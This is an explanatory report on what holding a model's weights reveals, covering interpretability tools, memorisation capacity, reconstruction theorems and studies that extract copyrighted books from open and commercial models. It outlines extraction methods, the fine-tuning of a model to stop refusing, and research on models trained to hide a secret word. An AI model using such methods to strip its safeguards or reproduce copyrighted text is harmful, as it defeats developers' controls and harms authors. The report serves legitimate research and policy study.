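# What Holding an AI Model's Weights Gives You as Interpretability Improves

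## What a weights file is and what a holder can do with it

A trained AI model comes as a file of numbers called weights. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies the calculations and their order, the weights fully determine how the model behaves on any input, as Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. A holder is anyone with a complete copy of the weights, such as the company that trained the model, a member of the public who downloaded it, a thief, or an expert given access by a court. If the company lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight.

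A holder may be able to find out things that the developer never recorded or would rather keep private, such as what information the model contains, what is hidden from its users, and which texts or pictures it was trained on. Some of the tools for this come from interpretability, the field that tries to work out what models learn and why they behave as they do. These tools are improving, but how much they add to what a holder could find out without them is a separate question. The answer affects how closely developers guard weights and whether they publish them.

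### How training fills the file

A language model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and the weights are the strengths of the connections between them. The weights start as random numbers. The training program takes a passage of text, has the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and then shifts each weight very slightly in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous collection of text, and nobody decides what a particular weight should mean. After training, a model given "once upon a" will probably continue with "time", an example from *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025).

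At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the file for a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 GB, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Someone could search 140 GB of letters for a name, but the same search in a weights file finds nothing, even if the model can recite that person's biography, because the file doesn't store each fact in its own place. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that single units tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields* (Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2025) describes the traditional view that weights are opaque by-products of optimisation.

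That view now needs a qualification, at least for tiny networks. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no tools, the 17,253 raw weights of a small game-playing network (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*). The model correctly named the game as Breakout and put its confidence at 99%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, objected that some results in the same post rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers.

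*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a stricter test. Its prompt gave only layer shapes, colour channels and numbers, whereas Takehi and colleagues' prompt had labelled what each input to the network represented. Ahmed pasted the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 each, into Claude Opus 5.5. The model's arithmetic was good, and it correctly worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. It was much worse at identifying what the networks were for. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of animal and vehicle pictures, but also answered CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on photographs of fast food. When Ahmed renumbered a CIFAR-10 network's outputs, the model still found the group of vehicle outputs but misidentified every class pair that it interpreted, apparently because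 it was relying on the collection's usual order. Most of these were single runs, on one model.

None of these examples approaches the scale of a full-size language model, which has more than half a million times as many weights as Ahmed's networks. Ahmed reports that Astra could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but could once it saw their attention patterns, which appear only when a model runs. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) adds that Astra's edits to larger language models involved code and repeated evaluation. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, describes it as being in its "infant phase".

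### Four things a holder can do

The simplest thing a holder can do with the weights is run the model. The holder can enter text and read the output as often as the hardware allows, with no company filter in between. The holder can also see the probability of every possible next token, and can write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue. Methods that use only inputs and outputs are called black-box methods. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) uses the term broadly enough to include having the model finish a half-written user message.

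A holder can go further and continue training the model on new examples, which turns the original, or base, model into a fine-tuned model with slightly different weights. This can take very little data. Cywiński and colleagues taught Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, using 300 conversations and some extra examples of not giving the word away. A holder can also do the opposite and train a model to stop refusing, then ask it directly for what it would have withheld.

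The holder can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input. In the usual design, each token has a list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to those numbers. The holder can save the list at any layer.

Finally, the holder can analyse the weights themselves, which is the hardest option. One way is to subtract the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and study the difference. *Watch the Weights* (2025) does this to look for hidden capabilities without the training data. A more ambitious approach breaks a single model's weights into parts that each do something simple. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices. They choose these so that only a few matter for any given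 input, and the output is preserved even when an adversary picks which of the others to remove. They have done this for a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, roughly a thousandth of the 70 billion above.

The computation required is the obstacle to decomposing larger models. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced it by recovering only the parts that handle inputs of interest. They isolated the parts a four-block model uses for CSS, the code that styles web pages, with about 7% of the computation the full decomposition took. In a 12-block model, they removed and rewrote memorised sequences with negligible effect on other inputs.

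Methods that use activations or weights are called white-box methods, though usage is not quite settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls limited access to activations "grey-box" and keeps "white-box" for full access, including the ability to fine-tune.

An ordinary paying user of a closed model can only run it through the company's interface. They can't access its weights, its activations, or its gradients, which training uses to decide which way to move each weight. Some companies have sold fine-tuning as a service, but the customer supplies examples and never receives the resulting file. Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, though *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that the number of tokens varies and may be as low as five. Professional testers often have no more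 access than ordinary users, since black-box access is typical in outside evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### Tools for reading activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies the activations by a set of learned numbers, adds a constant and converts the result to a yes or no. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that Bürger and colleagues trained on activations from Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, as it processed true and false statements. Using activations from layer 12, the probe distinguished true from false with 94% accuracy in unambiguous test cases. A probe's success shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. A complicated enough probe can also find patterns in noise, so a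 sensible check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable concept. If a layer produces several thousand numbers per token, those numbers mark a point in a space with that many dimensions, and moving the point in one direction might correspond to "more to do with gold". Researchers turned to directions because single units are often polysemantic. Barez and colleagues accept a feature only if its strength predicts when the concept is present and turning it up or down changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Even then, the feature may be only one of several places where the model represents the concept.

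A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without a list of what to look for. It is a separate network that converts an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z* of feature strengths, then rebuilds the vector from that list as *ĥ*. Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The squared error keeps the rebuilt vector close to the original, while the penalty on *z*, scaled by λ, pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. A person or another language model then names each feature based on the texts that activate it most. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the features hardly ever activate. Ready-made SAEs exist for several open-weight models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, so holders of those models can skip the training.

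The logit lens turns intermediate activations into word predictions. A model's last step multiplies the final layer's activations by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies that step at an earlier layer. The result roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. When Cywiński and colleagues asked their model for its secret word, it replied with an apology and a refusal, but the logit lens at a middle layer gave "gold" as the top token, with "sorry" just below. An SAE on the same layer found features for precious metals. The researchers picked this example for its clarity. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite a middle layer's top token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

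All of these tools read activations, so the holder must first find an input that makes the model use the information. Bushnaq and colleagues note that networks do not appear to use all their weights on every input. A unit whose output is zero passes nothing on. If a model has learned a password but the prompt is about soup, the activations may contain no trace of the password. Finding the right input was easy in the "gold" example because the researchers knew there was a secret word and asked for it, but a holder who suspects nothing would not know to ask.

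Analysing the weights could in principle get around this, but finding a feature in the activations does not directly show which weights create or use it, as *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) observes. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition still requires running the model on text to learn which parts matter when. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base comes closer to avoiding the need for inputs, provided the holder has both files.

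### Memorisation, extraction and reconstruction

A holder can sometimes recover a piece of the training data itself. Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing with copyright law in mind, say that a model has memorised such a piece when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. Their example is a *New York Times* investigation of the city's taxi trade. Prompted with text from the article, OpenAI's GPT-4 produced several paragraphs that differ from the original in little more than a few phrases, such as "its yellow cabs" for "its signature yellow cabs". On their account, the model memorised the article during training, so the article was in the weights before anyone typed a prompt.

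Extraction is deliberately getting a model to output memorised data. Researchers at Google DeepMind prompted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with the name "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a grainy, slightly shifted copy of a photograph of her from its training set. Extraction is also the usual way to measure memorisation, but it undercounts it. The researchers counted an image only if it matched the original almost pixel for pixel, knowing they would miss other memorised images.

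Reconstruction is broader than extraction and covers recovery by any means. If someone recovered the Lotz photograph by calculation on the weights, without prompting the model, that would be reconstruction but not extraction. An image that only shows a recognisable subject is neither. For example, a user had OpenAI's DALL·E 3 generate an image of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. Vader is recognisable, but the image does not copy any training picture.

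### What reading has to add

This report tests the claim that better interpretability tools can let someone learn things from an unchanged weights file that nobody could have learned when it was new. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens show how that might happen. The logit lens, from 2020, treats activations from the middle of a model as if they were already in the format of the last layer, which they often are not. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, instead estimates how a change at a middle layer would alter the model's later output, averaged over many prompts. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it gives its most informative readings between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

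Other researchers train language models to answer questions about activations in plain English. Barez and colleagues report a serious and common problem with this method. The answering model may reconstruct the original input from the activations and infer its answer from that input, in which case a holder who supplied the input learns nothing new.

So a striking readout is weak evidence for the claim by itself, because a cleverly worded question or an afternoon of retraining might also have revealed the secret word. Each result from reading activations or weights needs to be compared with what the same holder could get by running and retraining the model with similar time and computing power.

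In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured part of this but left out retraining. They trained probes on a model's outputs alone, then added token probabilities or raw scores, then hidden layers, starting with those nearest the output. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe. More queries and bigger probes mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating how differently small classifiers treat two groups. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. They also tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The crucial gain in those tests came from adding the hidden layer nearest the output, and access to more layers did not always help the probe detect kinds of lie it had not seen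 in training.

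## What theory says weights can hold and reveal

Better interpretability tools can't remove every limit on what a holder can learn. A file of a given size holds only so much information, and if two training sets produce exactly the same weights, nobody can tell from the weights alone which one the developer used. Other limits come from computing time or the lack of a good search method, and those may shrink as the tools improve.

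### How much a weight can hold

A model that correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have seen that question in training, or it may be able to multiply. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two possibilities by means of compression. Anyone with a language model can use it to compress text, and a passage to which the model gives probability *p* takes up about −log₂ *p* bits. The researchers compare the trained model with a reference model that has learned the general patterns of such text. What they call unintended memorisation is

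mem(*x*) = H(*x* | reference) − H(*x* | reference and trained model),

where H is the number of bits needed to write down the passage *x* with the help of those models. If a passage takes 300 bits with the reference model alone and 200 once the trained model is available too, the trained model has memorised 100 bits of it. Anything the reference model could already predict counts as generalisation.

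To measure how much a model can memorise in total, Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. The models memorised small collections completely, but as the collections grew, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.9 million weights stopped at roughly 25 million bits, or 3 MB. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

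The number of bits a model stores per weight depends on the set-up and on how often it sees each fact. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could perfectly learn a list of random facts, each in the form "Paris, capital of, France". For their larger lists they got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight. The core of the network hardly had to grow as the lists got longer, so they suggest that language models may have much more room for knowledge than earlier estimates implied. But the table that gives each token its own list of numbers did grow with the facts, and in the largest test it contained 99% of the weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per weight for random labels. Basareh and colleagues also cite a result by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, whose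 models stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit after 100 times.

At 3.6 bits each, 70 billion weights would hold 31.5 GB. FineWeb, a large public collection of web training text described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), has 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 60 TB, or around 1,900 times what the model could hold. (Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at only about 7 TB on disk, which would still be over 200 times too much.) Spread evenly across the collection, the model's capacity is one bit for every 60 tokens. No future tool will recover the entire collection from the weights, whatever the exact capacity per weight, because the whole file is only 140 GB.

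The capacity limit applies only to the total a model can store, and the model can divide that total unevenly among texts, so the limit doesn't show that any particular text is safe. A novel of 100,000 words takes up about 600 KB as plain text, and even a full megabyte is less than one part in 30,000 of 31.5 GB. The model therefore has room for thousands of novels if training favours them.

Morris and colleagues' results on real text need the same caution, because they describe the average passage in data from which the researchers had carefully removed duplicates. They found that once a collection was large enough, a model completed passages from its training data about as often as passages it had never seen, so they attributed the successes to generalisation. They also predict that for models trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, a standard test of whether a passage was in the training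 data will do no better than guessing. The 70-billion-weight model above would have more than 200 tokens per weight. These results don't cover unusual passages such as a much-quoted page of a famous book, and other researchers have recovered long stretches of some books from released models.

There is good evidence that models divide their capacity unevenly, at least for facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Larger models answered more of the obscure questions correctly, and accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size. Li's explanation is that each model has a rough cut-off for how common a fact must be on the web to be retained. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights couldn't reliably name both the specialism and one real work of computer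 scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Retaining a fact is different from storing a text word for word, but both take up capacity in the same weights.

### Different data, the same weights

Even if the weights have plenty of room for the training data, someone who holds them may be unable to recover it. Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, gives a simple example. A straight line fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) is *f*(*x*) = *x*, and so is a line fitted to (1, 1) and (2, 2). Someone who has the line and knows exactly how the fitting works still can't tell which pair of points produced it. Wynne notes that researchers tend to treat a failed reconstruction as a weakness of the method, when it may be a property of the model.

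Such a model preserves only a summary of the data, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic. For linear regression, the summary consists of a few sums. Wynne works through a model, fitted to 434 pairs, that predicts young children's test scores from their mothers' IQ scores. A perfect match to that model would fix totals such as the sum of the squared scores, but not any one family's scores. A richer model preserves a richer summary. A regression on *x* and *x*², for instance, preserves sums of powers of *x* up to the fourth.

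Wynne extends this to neural networks with a theorem about gradients. The gradient for a training example lists how much the model's error on that example would change if each weight rose slightly. If two datasets have the same total gradient at the final weights, the usual reconstruction methods cannot distinguish them. Wider and deeper networks have more varied gradients, so they generally reveal more about their training data.

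### Working back from the change in weights

These methods rely on the way training moves the weights. Each step of ordinary gradient descent shifts them by a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example. If the gradients stay roughly constant throughout training, the total change is approximately a weighted sum too:

Δ*θ* ≈ *α*₁∇*f*(*x*₁) + *α*₂∇*f*(*x*₂) + … + *α*ₙ∇*f*(*x*ₙ).

Here Δ*θ* is the final weights minus the starting weights, ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) is the gradient of the model's output at training example *x*ᵢ, and *α*ᵢ measures how strongly that example influenced Δ*θ*. A holder who knows both sets of weights can calculate Δ*θ*. The holder then generates random candidate examples, computes their gradients, and finds the weighted sum of those gradients that comes closest to Δ*θ*. Next, the holder adjusts the candidates to reduce the remaining mismatch. After thousands of rounds,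 the candidates may come to resemble the real training examples.

A linear model shows why this can work and how it fails. Take *f*(*x*) = *θ*·*x*, with two weights that start at zero. The gradient of *f* with respect to the weights is the example itself, so the final weights are a weighted sum of the training examples. Suppose training ends at *θ* = (3, 4). A holder who knows there was only one example can infer that it lies on the line through (0, 0) and (3, 4), but can't determine its length, because the example (3, 4) with target 25 and the example (6, 8) with target 50 both lead to these weights.

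With two examples, the holder can't recover even their directions, because *θ* is a sum that many different pairs could have produced. The examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) with targets 3 and 4 give *θ* = (3, 4), but so do (1, 1) and (1, −1) with targets 7 and −1, and so do any number of other pairs.

*Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a second linear layer doesn't help, because the equations used for reconstruction still determine only a weighted sum of the examples. If the hidden units square their inputs, the equations determine only a table of weighted products. If they cube their inputs or use a higher power, the equations can determine the individual examples that matter to the final weights, provided the examples are independent and of equal length and the network is wide enough. For cubes and colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which contain 3,072 numbers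 each, the result requires at least 4.7 million hidden units.

Many practical networks instead use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. While the same units stay on, such a network behaves like a linear one, and the old ambiguity returns. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove this for a reconstruction method that Haim and colleagues introduced in 2022. That method needs no starting weights. It relies on the fact that certain classifiers, trained long enough, end up with weights that are a weighted sum of gradients at the examples nearest the decision boundary.

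Refael and colleagues show that a holder could merge two examples with the same label and the same active units into one in-between example, or split one example into two, and still satisfy the equations exactly. If the training data leave some direction of the input space unused, false datasets that satisfy the equations can be arbitrarily far from the real one. The equations are also easier to satisfy with false data when the network has trained more completely.

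A holder who knows something about the data beforehand can get around this limit. Haim and colleagues had recovered recognisable training pictures, but they had set their search to look for valid pixel values. Refael and colleagues removed that help by shifting every pixel in the training pictures by a constant that they did not give the search. After a small shift, the reconstructions kept only vague traces of a few pictures, and after a large one the method failed entirely. Most holders know at least whether a model was trained on photographs or English text, so the theorem is less reassuring in practice than its title suggests. Refael and colleagues concede that someone might infer the missing knowledge from the model itself.

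### What the guarantees prove

Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, ask how many weights a model needs before its whole training set can be reconstructed from them. They find that full reconstruction becomes possible when the number of weights, *p*, is much larger than *dn*, where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the number of values in each. In one experiment they used 50 pictures of frogs and 50 of trucks, again with 3,072 values each. A model with 100 weights could fit the labels, but reconstruction began to work only at around 307,000 weights. With ten times that number, the recovered pictures looked the same as the originals, although with some random seeds a few came out as photographic negatives.

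Their theorem proves less than the experiment might suggest. It assumes that the holder knows which combinations of features the training examples span, but a real holder has only one vector from that space. It is still unknown whether every perfect solution to the search is the true dataset, and whether an efficient search will find one.

Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, partly answer the first question. Earlier guarantees for this kind of search applied only to infinitely wide networks. Theirs covers a finite network with two layers, under these conditions:

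- The first layer is random and never changes. Training adjusts only the second layer, starting from zero, and reaches an exact minimum of the squared error.
- The units' outputs are bounded, which excludes ReLU.
- All examples have the same known length, no two are closer together than some distance Δ, and each has at least a minimum influence on the final weights.
- The holder solves the search problem perfectly.

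If the network is wide enough, then with high probability every training example has a reconstructed one within Δ of it. The width the theorem requires grows at least in proportion to *d* × *n*⁴, so ten times as many examples would need at least 10,000 times the width. Iurada and colleagues' experiments succeeded with far smaller networks than the theorem requires. The theorem shows that reconstruction is possible in principle for this kind of model, but it is a poor guide to when reconstruction starts to work.

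Real data can make the task easier. If all the examples lie in a smaller space of *r* dimensions, Tansley and colleagues show that *r* replaces *d* in the requirement. A holder may be able to find that space, because under ordinary gradient descent each row of the change in a network's first layer is a combination of training inputs. In a test on artificial data, finding the space this way roughly halved the width needed. The researchers also recovered pictures from networks of up to five layers with every layer trained. The theorem doesn't cover that case, and those networks had only 10 or 100 training pictures.

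### Present but out of reach

Even where the weights determine the data uniquely, recovering the data still requires a search. Shen and colleagues describe this search as full of plateaus, where small changes to the candidates bring no improvement. They split a stuck candidate into several slightly different ones and continue from there. This improved several existing methods, but it does not guarantee reaching the right answer.

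Activations have the same gap between what is determined and what is computable, but it is much easier to close. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof that, under conditions which the language model GPT-2 meets, no two texts produce the same set of final-layer activations. The activations therefore identify the text, and the remaining problem is to compute it efficiently. Guessing a whole 20-token text from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take up to 50,000²⁰ attempts. But the activations at each position depend only on the text so far, so a holder could find the first token, then the second, and finish in at most a million attempts. Weights offer no such order, because every training example contributes to the same sum and the holder has to disentangle them all together.

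Most of the conditions behind the guarantees fail for a large language model. The training data are too large, since 15 trillion tokens outnumber 70 billion weights by more than 200 to one, even if each token counts as a single unknown. Iurada and colleagues suspect that full reconstruction is then impossible because there are too few bits, though they add that a model might still memorise unusual examples. Exact convergence also fails, because a model with room for one bit per 60 tokens can't fit every token perfectly.

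The training process is different too. All the layers of a language model change together, so the gradients at the end differ from those at the start. Developers also use more elaborate optimisers than plain gradient descent, which Refael and colleagues say makes the analysis harder. Adam, a common one, rescales the update to each weight separately, so the total change is no longer a simple weighted sum of gradients. Developers seldom publish the random starting weights. Text consists of separate tokens, so a search that moves its candidates in tiny steps may end at a point that doesn't correspond to any token.

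Fine-tuning restores some of these conditions. Cywiński and colleagues used 300 conversations to teach Gemma 2 9B its secret word. At 1,000 tokens each, those conversations would total 300,000 tokens, compared with about 9 billion weights. The starting weights are also available, because they are the base model's. None of the theorems covers a network of this kind, but practical attempts to recover fine-tuning data at least start with far fewer unknowns than weights.

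## Memorised text recovered from released models

Someone with a model's weights and a copy of a book doesn't need interpretability tools to find out how much of the book the model has memorised. They can run the model on the book's text and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. This method has recovered so much from released models that tools for reading activations or weights would have to work very well to improve on it.

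### The probability of a passage

The usual test for memorisation prompts a model with 50 tokens from a training text and generates the next 50 by taking the most probable token at each step. The model passes only if those 50 tokens match the original exactly. It can therefore fail on a passage that it would reproduce in full on one in three attempts if tokens were picked at random according to their probabilities.

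Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculate the probability that a model continues a passage word for word, a measure that Jamie Hayes and colleagues introduced. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

*p* = Pr(*z*₅₁ | *z*₁ … *z*₅₀) × Pr(*z*₅₂ | *z*₁ … *z*₅₁) × … × Pr(*z*₁₀₀ | *z*₁ … *z*₉₉).

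Here *z*₁ to *z*₅₀ are the prompt and *z*₅₁ to *z*₁₀₀ are the continuation. Because *p* is a product of 50 probabilities, it is usually tiny. For *p* to reach one half, the tokens need an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.5^(1/50), or about 0.986. If every token had a probability of 0.9, *p* would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 0.871 per token. Someone sampling from the model would need about 1,000 attempts on average to see a passage at that threshold once.

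A holder can avoid making those attempts by running the model once over all 100 tokens and multiplying together the probabilities it gives the book's actual tokens. The researchers considered only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a passage scores zero if any of its tokens ranks lower.

To test a whole book, researchers checked a 100-token window starting every 10 characters, which comes to about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

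A high score could come from predictable writing rather than memorisation, so the researchers also tested books published in 2025, after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, the most likely passage in Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* had about a ten-trillionth of the probability needed to reach the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it reached the threshold only for widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

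### Some books almost whole

The latest version of the study covers 200 books and 14 open-weight models, in more than 3,000 experiments that took 394 GPU-days. The books come from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent and that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100, which include bestsellers, obscure academic titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so an average over all 200 would be a poor estimate for Books3 as a whole. Earlier versions of the study covered 36 and then 50 books, and their figures shouldn't be mixed with these.

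Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 reached the threshold. But the model's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Coverage of *Harry Potter* remains high even when the required probability is well above 0.1%, as the table shows. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, is more typical.

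| Model | Book | Coverage at *p* ≥ 1% | Coverage at *p* ≥ 10% | Coverage at *p* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
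| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

A model the size of Llama 3.1 70B has room for thousands of novels, so capacity alone doesn't explain which ones it memorises. Heavily memorised books are often popular and may appear in the training data many times, in copies and quotations. How the developer trained the model also matters. Memorised text covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist* in Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of similar size from other companies. Newer Llama models also tend to have memorised more of a given book than older ones of the same size.

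Cooper and colleagues then had Llama 3.1 70B write out *Harry Potter* from the opening text "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, a method that pursues several promising continuations and keeps the most probable. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time, and about 100 lines of code fed each output back as the next prompt. When the model ended the text at the close of a chapter, the code inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics.

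The researchers describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested. Still, it gave them text they hadn't supplied. The coverage test can't do that. It needs the original text for the prompts and for checking the continuations, so a holder can only use it to find out whether a model has memorised a book they already have.

### Commercial models behind an interface

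People without the weights can sometimes recover whole books too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, using only the companies' interfaces. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They then measured the share of the book's words that appeared in the output in the right order, counting only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words.

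| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Cost, *Harry Potter* | Cost, *The Hobbit* | Cost, *A Game of Thrones* | Cost, *Frankenstein* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | $134.87 | $124.49 | $55.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | $0.52 | $0.36 | $0.38 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | $23.40 | $42.36 | $77.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | $0.16 | $0.16 | $0.19 |

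The costs cover only the requests to continue. A run could be expensive and recover little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most attempts across the four models recovered 10% of the book or less. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which was still about 3,700 words. None of GPT-4.1's text for that book met the standard, although it followed elements of the plot and used the characters' names.

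The figures don't show which model has memorised the most, because each comes from a single run and the researchers chose different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4% doesn't show whether the later chapters are in its weights.

### What the weights add

Ahmed and colleagues received only text from the interfaces, with no token probabilities. Without these, a passage's probability can only be estimated by querying the model repeatedly. Testing the 27,000 windows in *The Great Gatsby* at the 0.1% threshold would take about 27 million queries, at about 1,000 per window. Someone who holds the weights can calculate the exact probabilities with 27,000 runs of the model.

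Those runs take fairly little computing. Scanning *We Were Eight Years in Power* with Llama 3.1 70B took about an hour and a half on four A100 data-centre chips. The holder can repeat the scan with other prompts as often as they like, use search methods that an interface may not offer, and read the output without a company filtering it. The holder's copy also stays the same, whereas a company can withdraw a model from its interface. By the end of November 2025, for example, users could no longer select Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's own chat interface.

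Exact probabilities also reveal memorised text that a model would practically never output. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) paired each of four books in Books3 with a book the same author published after Llama 3.1 was trained, such as Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* with her later novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed quotations of older material, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven", from each later book and found the highest probability the model gave any remaining passage. They counted a passage in the earlier book as memorised if its probability exceeded that maximum.

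For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but virtually nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. However, the model would be likely to reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts per second.

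The thresholds depend on how well a single later book represents text the model hasn't seen, so the label "memorised" is less certain than it sounds. When the researchers made the thresholds 100,000 times stricter, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* counted as memorised fell to 55.6%, still far more than anyone could get by sampling.

These comparisons also bear on an objection to this research. Morris and colleagues, who measured how many bits a weight can hold, argued that models complete many training passages by generalising rather than remembering. Cooper and colleagues reply that such work treats passages as unseen when the training data contain near-copies of them. Their own results support the objection for short continuations. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open-weight model whose training data are public, 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article and checked the next 10. The model reproduced 7.54%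 of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of those from newer articles, so predictable writing could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

### Text the test misses

Low coverage doesn't show that a book is absent from the weights. In the study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues normally used 50-token prompts. With 800-token prompts, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. Long prompts don't make every book extractable, however. The researchers found little memorisation of Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her* at any prompt length. They tried long prompts on only a few books, one of which took 13 hours instead of an hour and a half. All the prompts were also the words immediately before the target passage, and the model may hold text that only a different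 kind of prompt would bring out.

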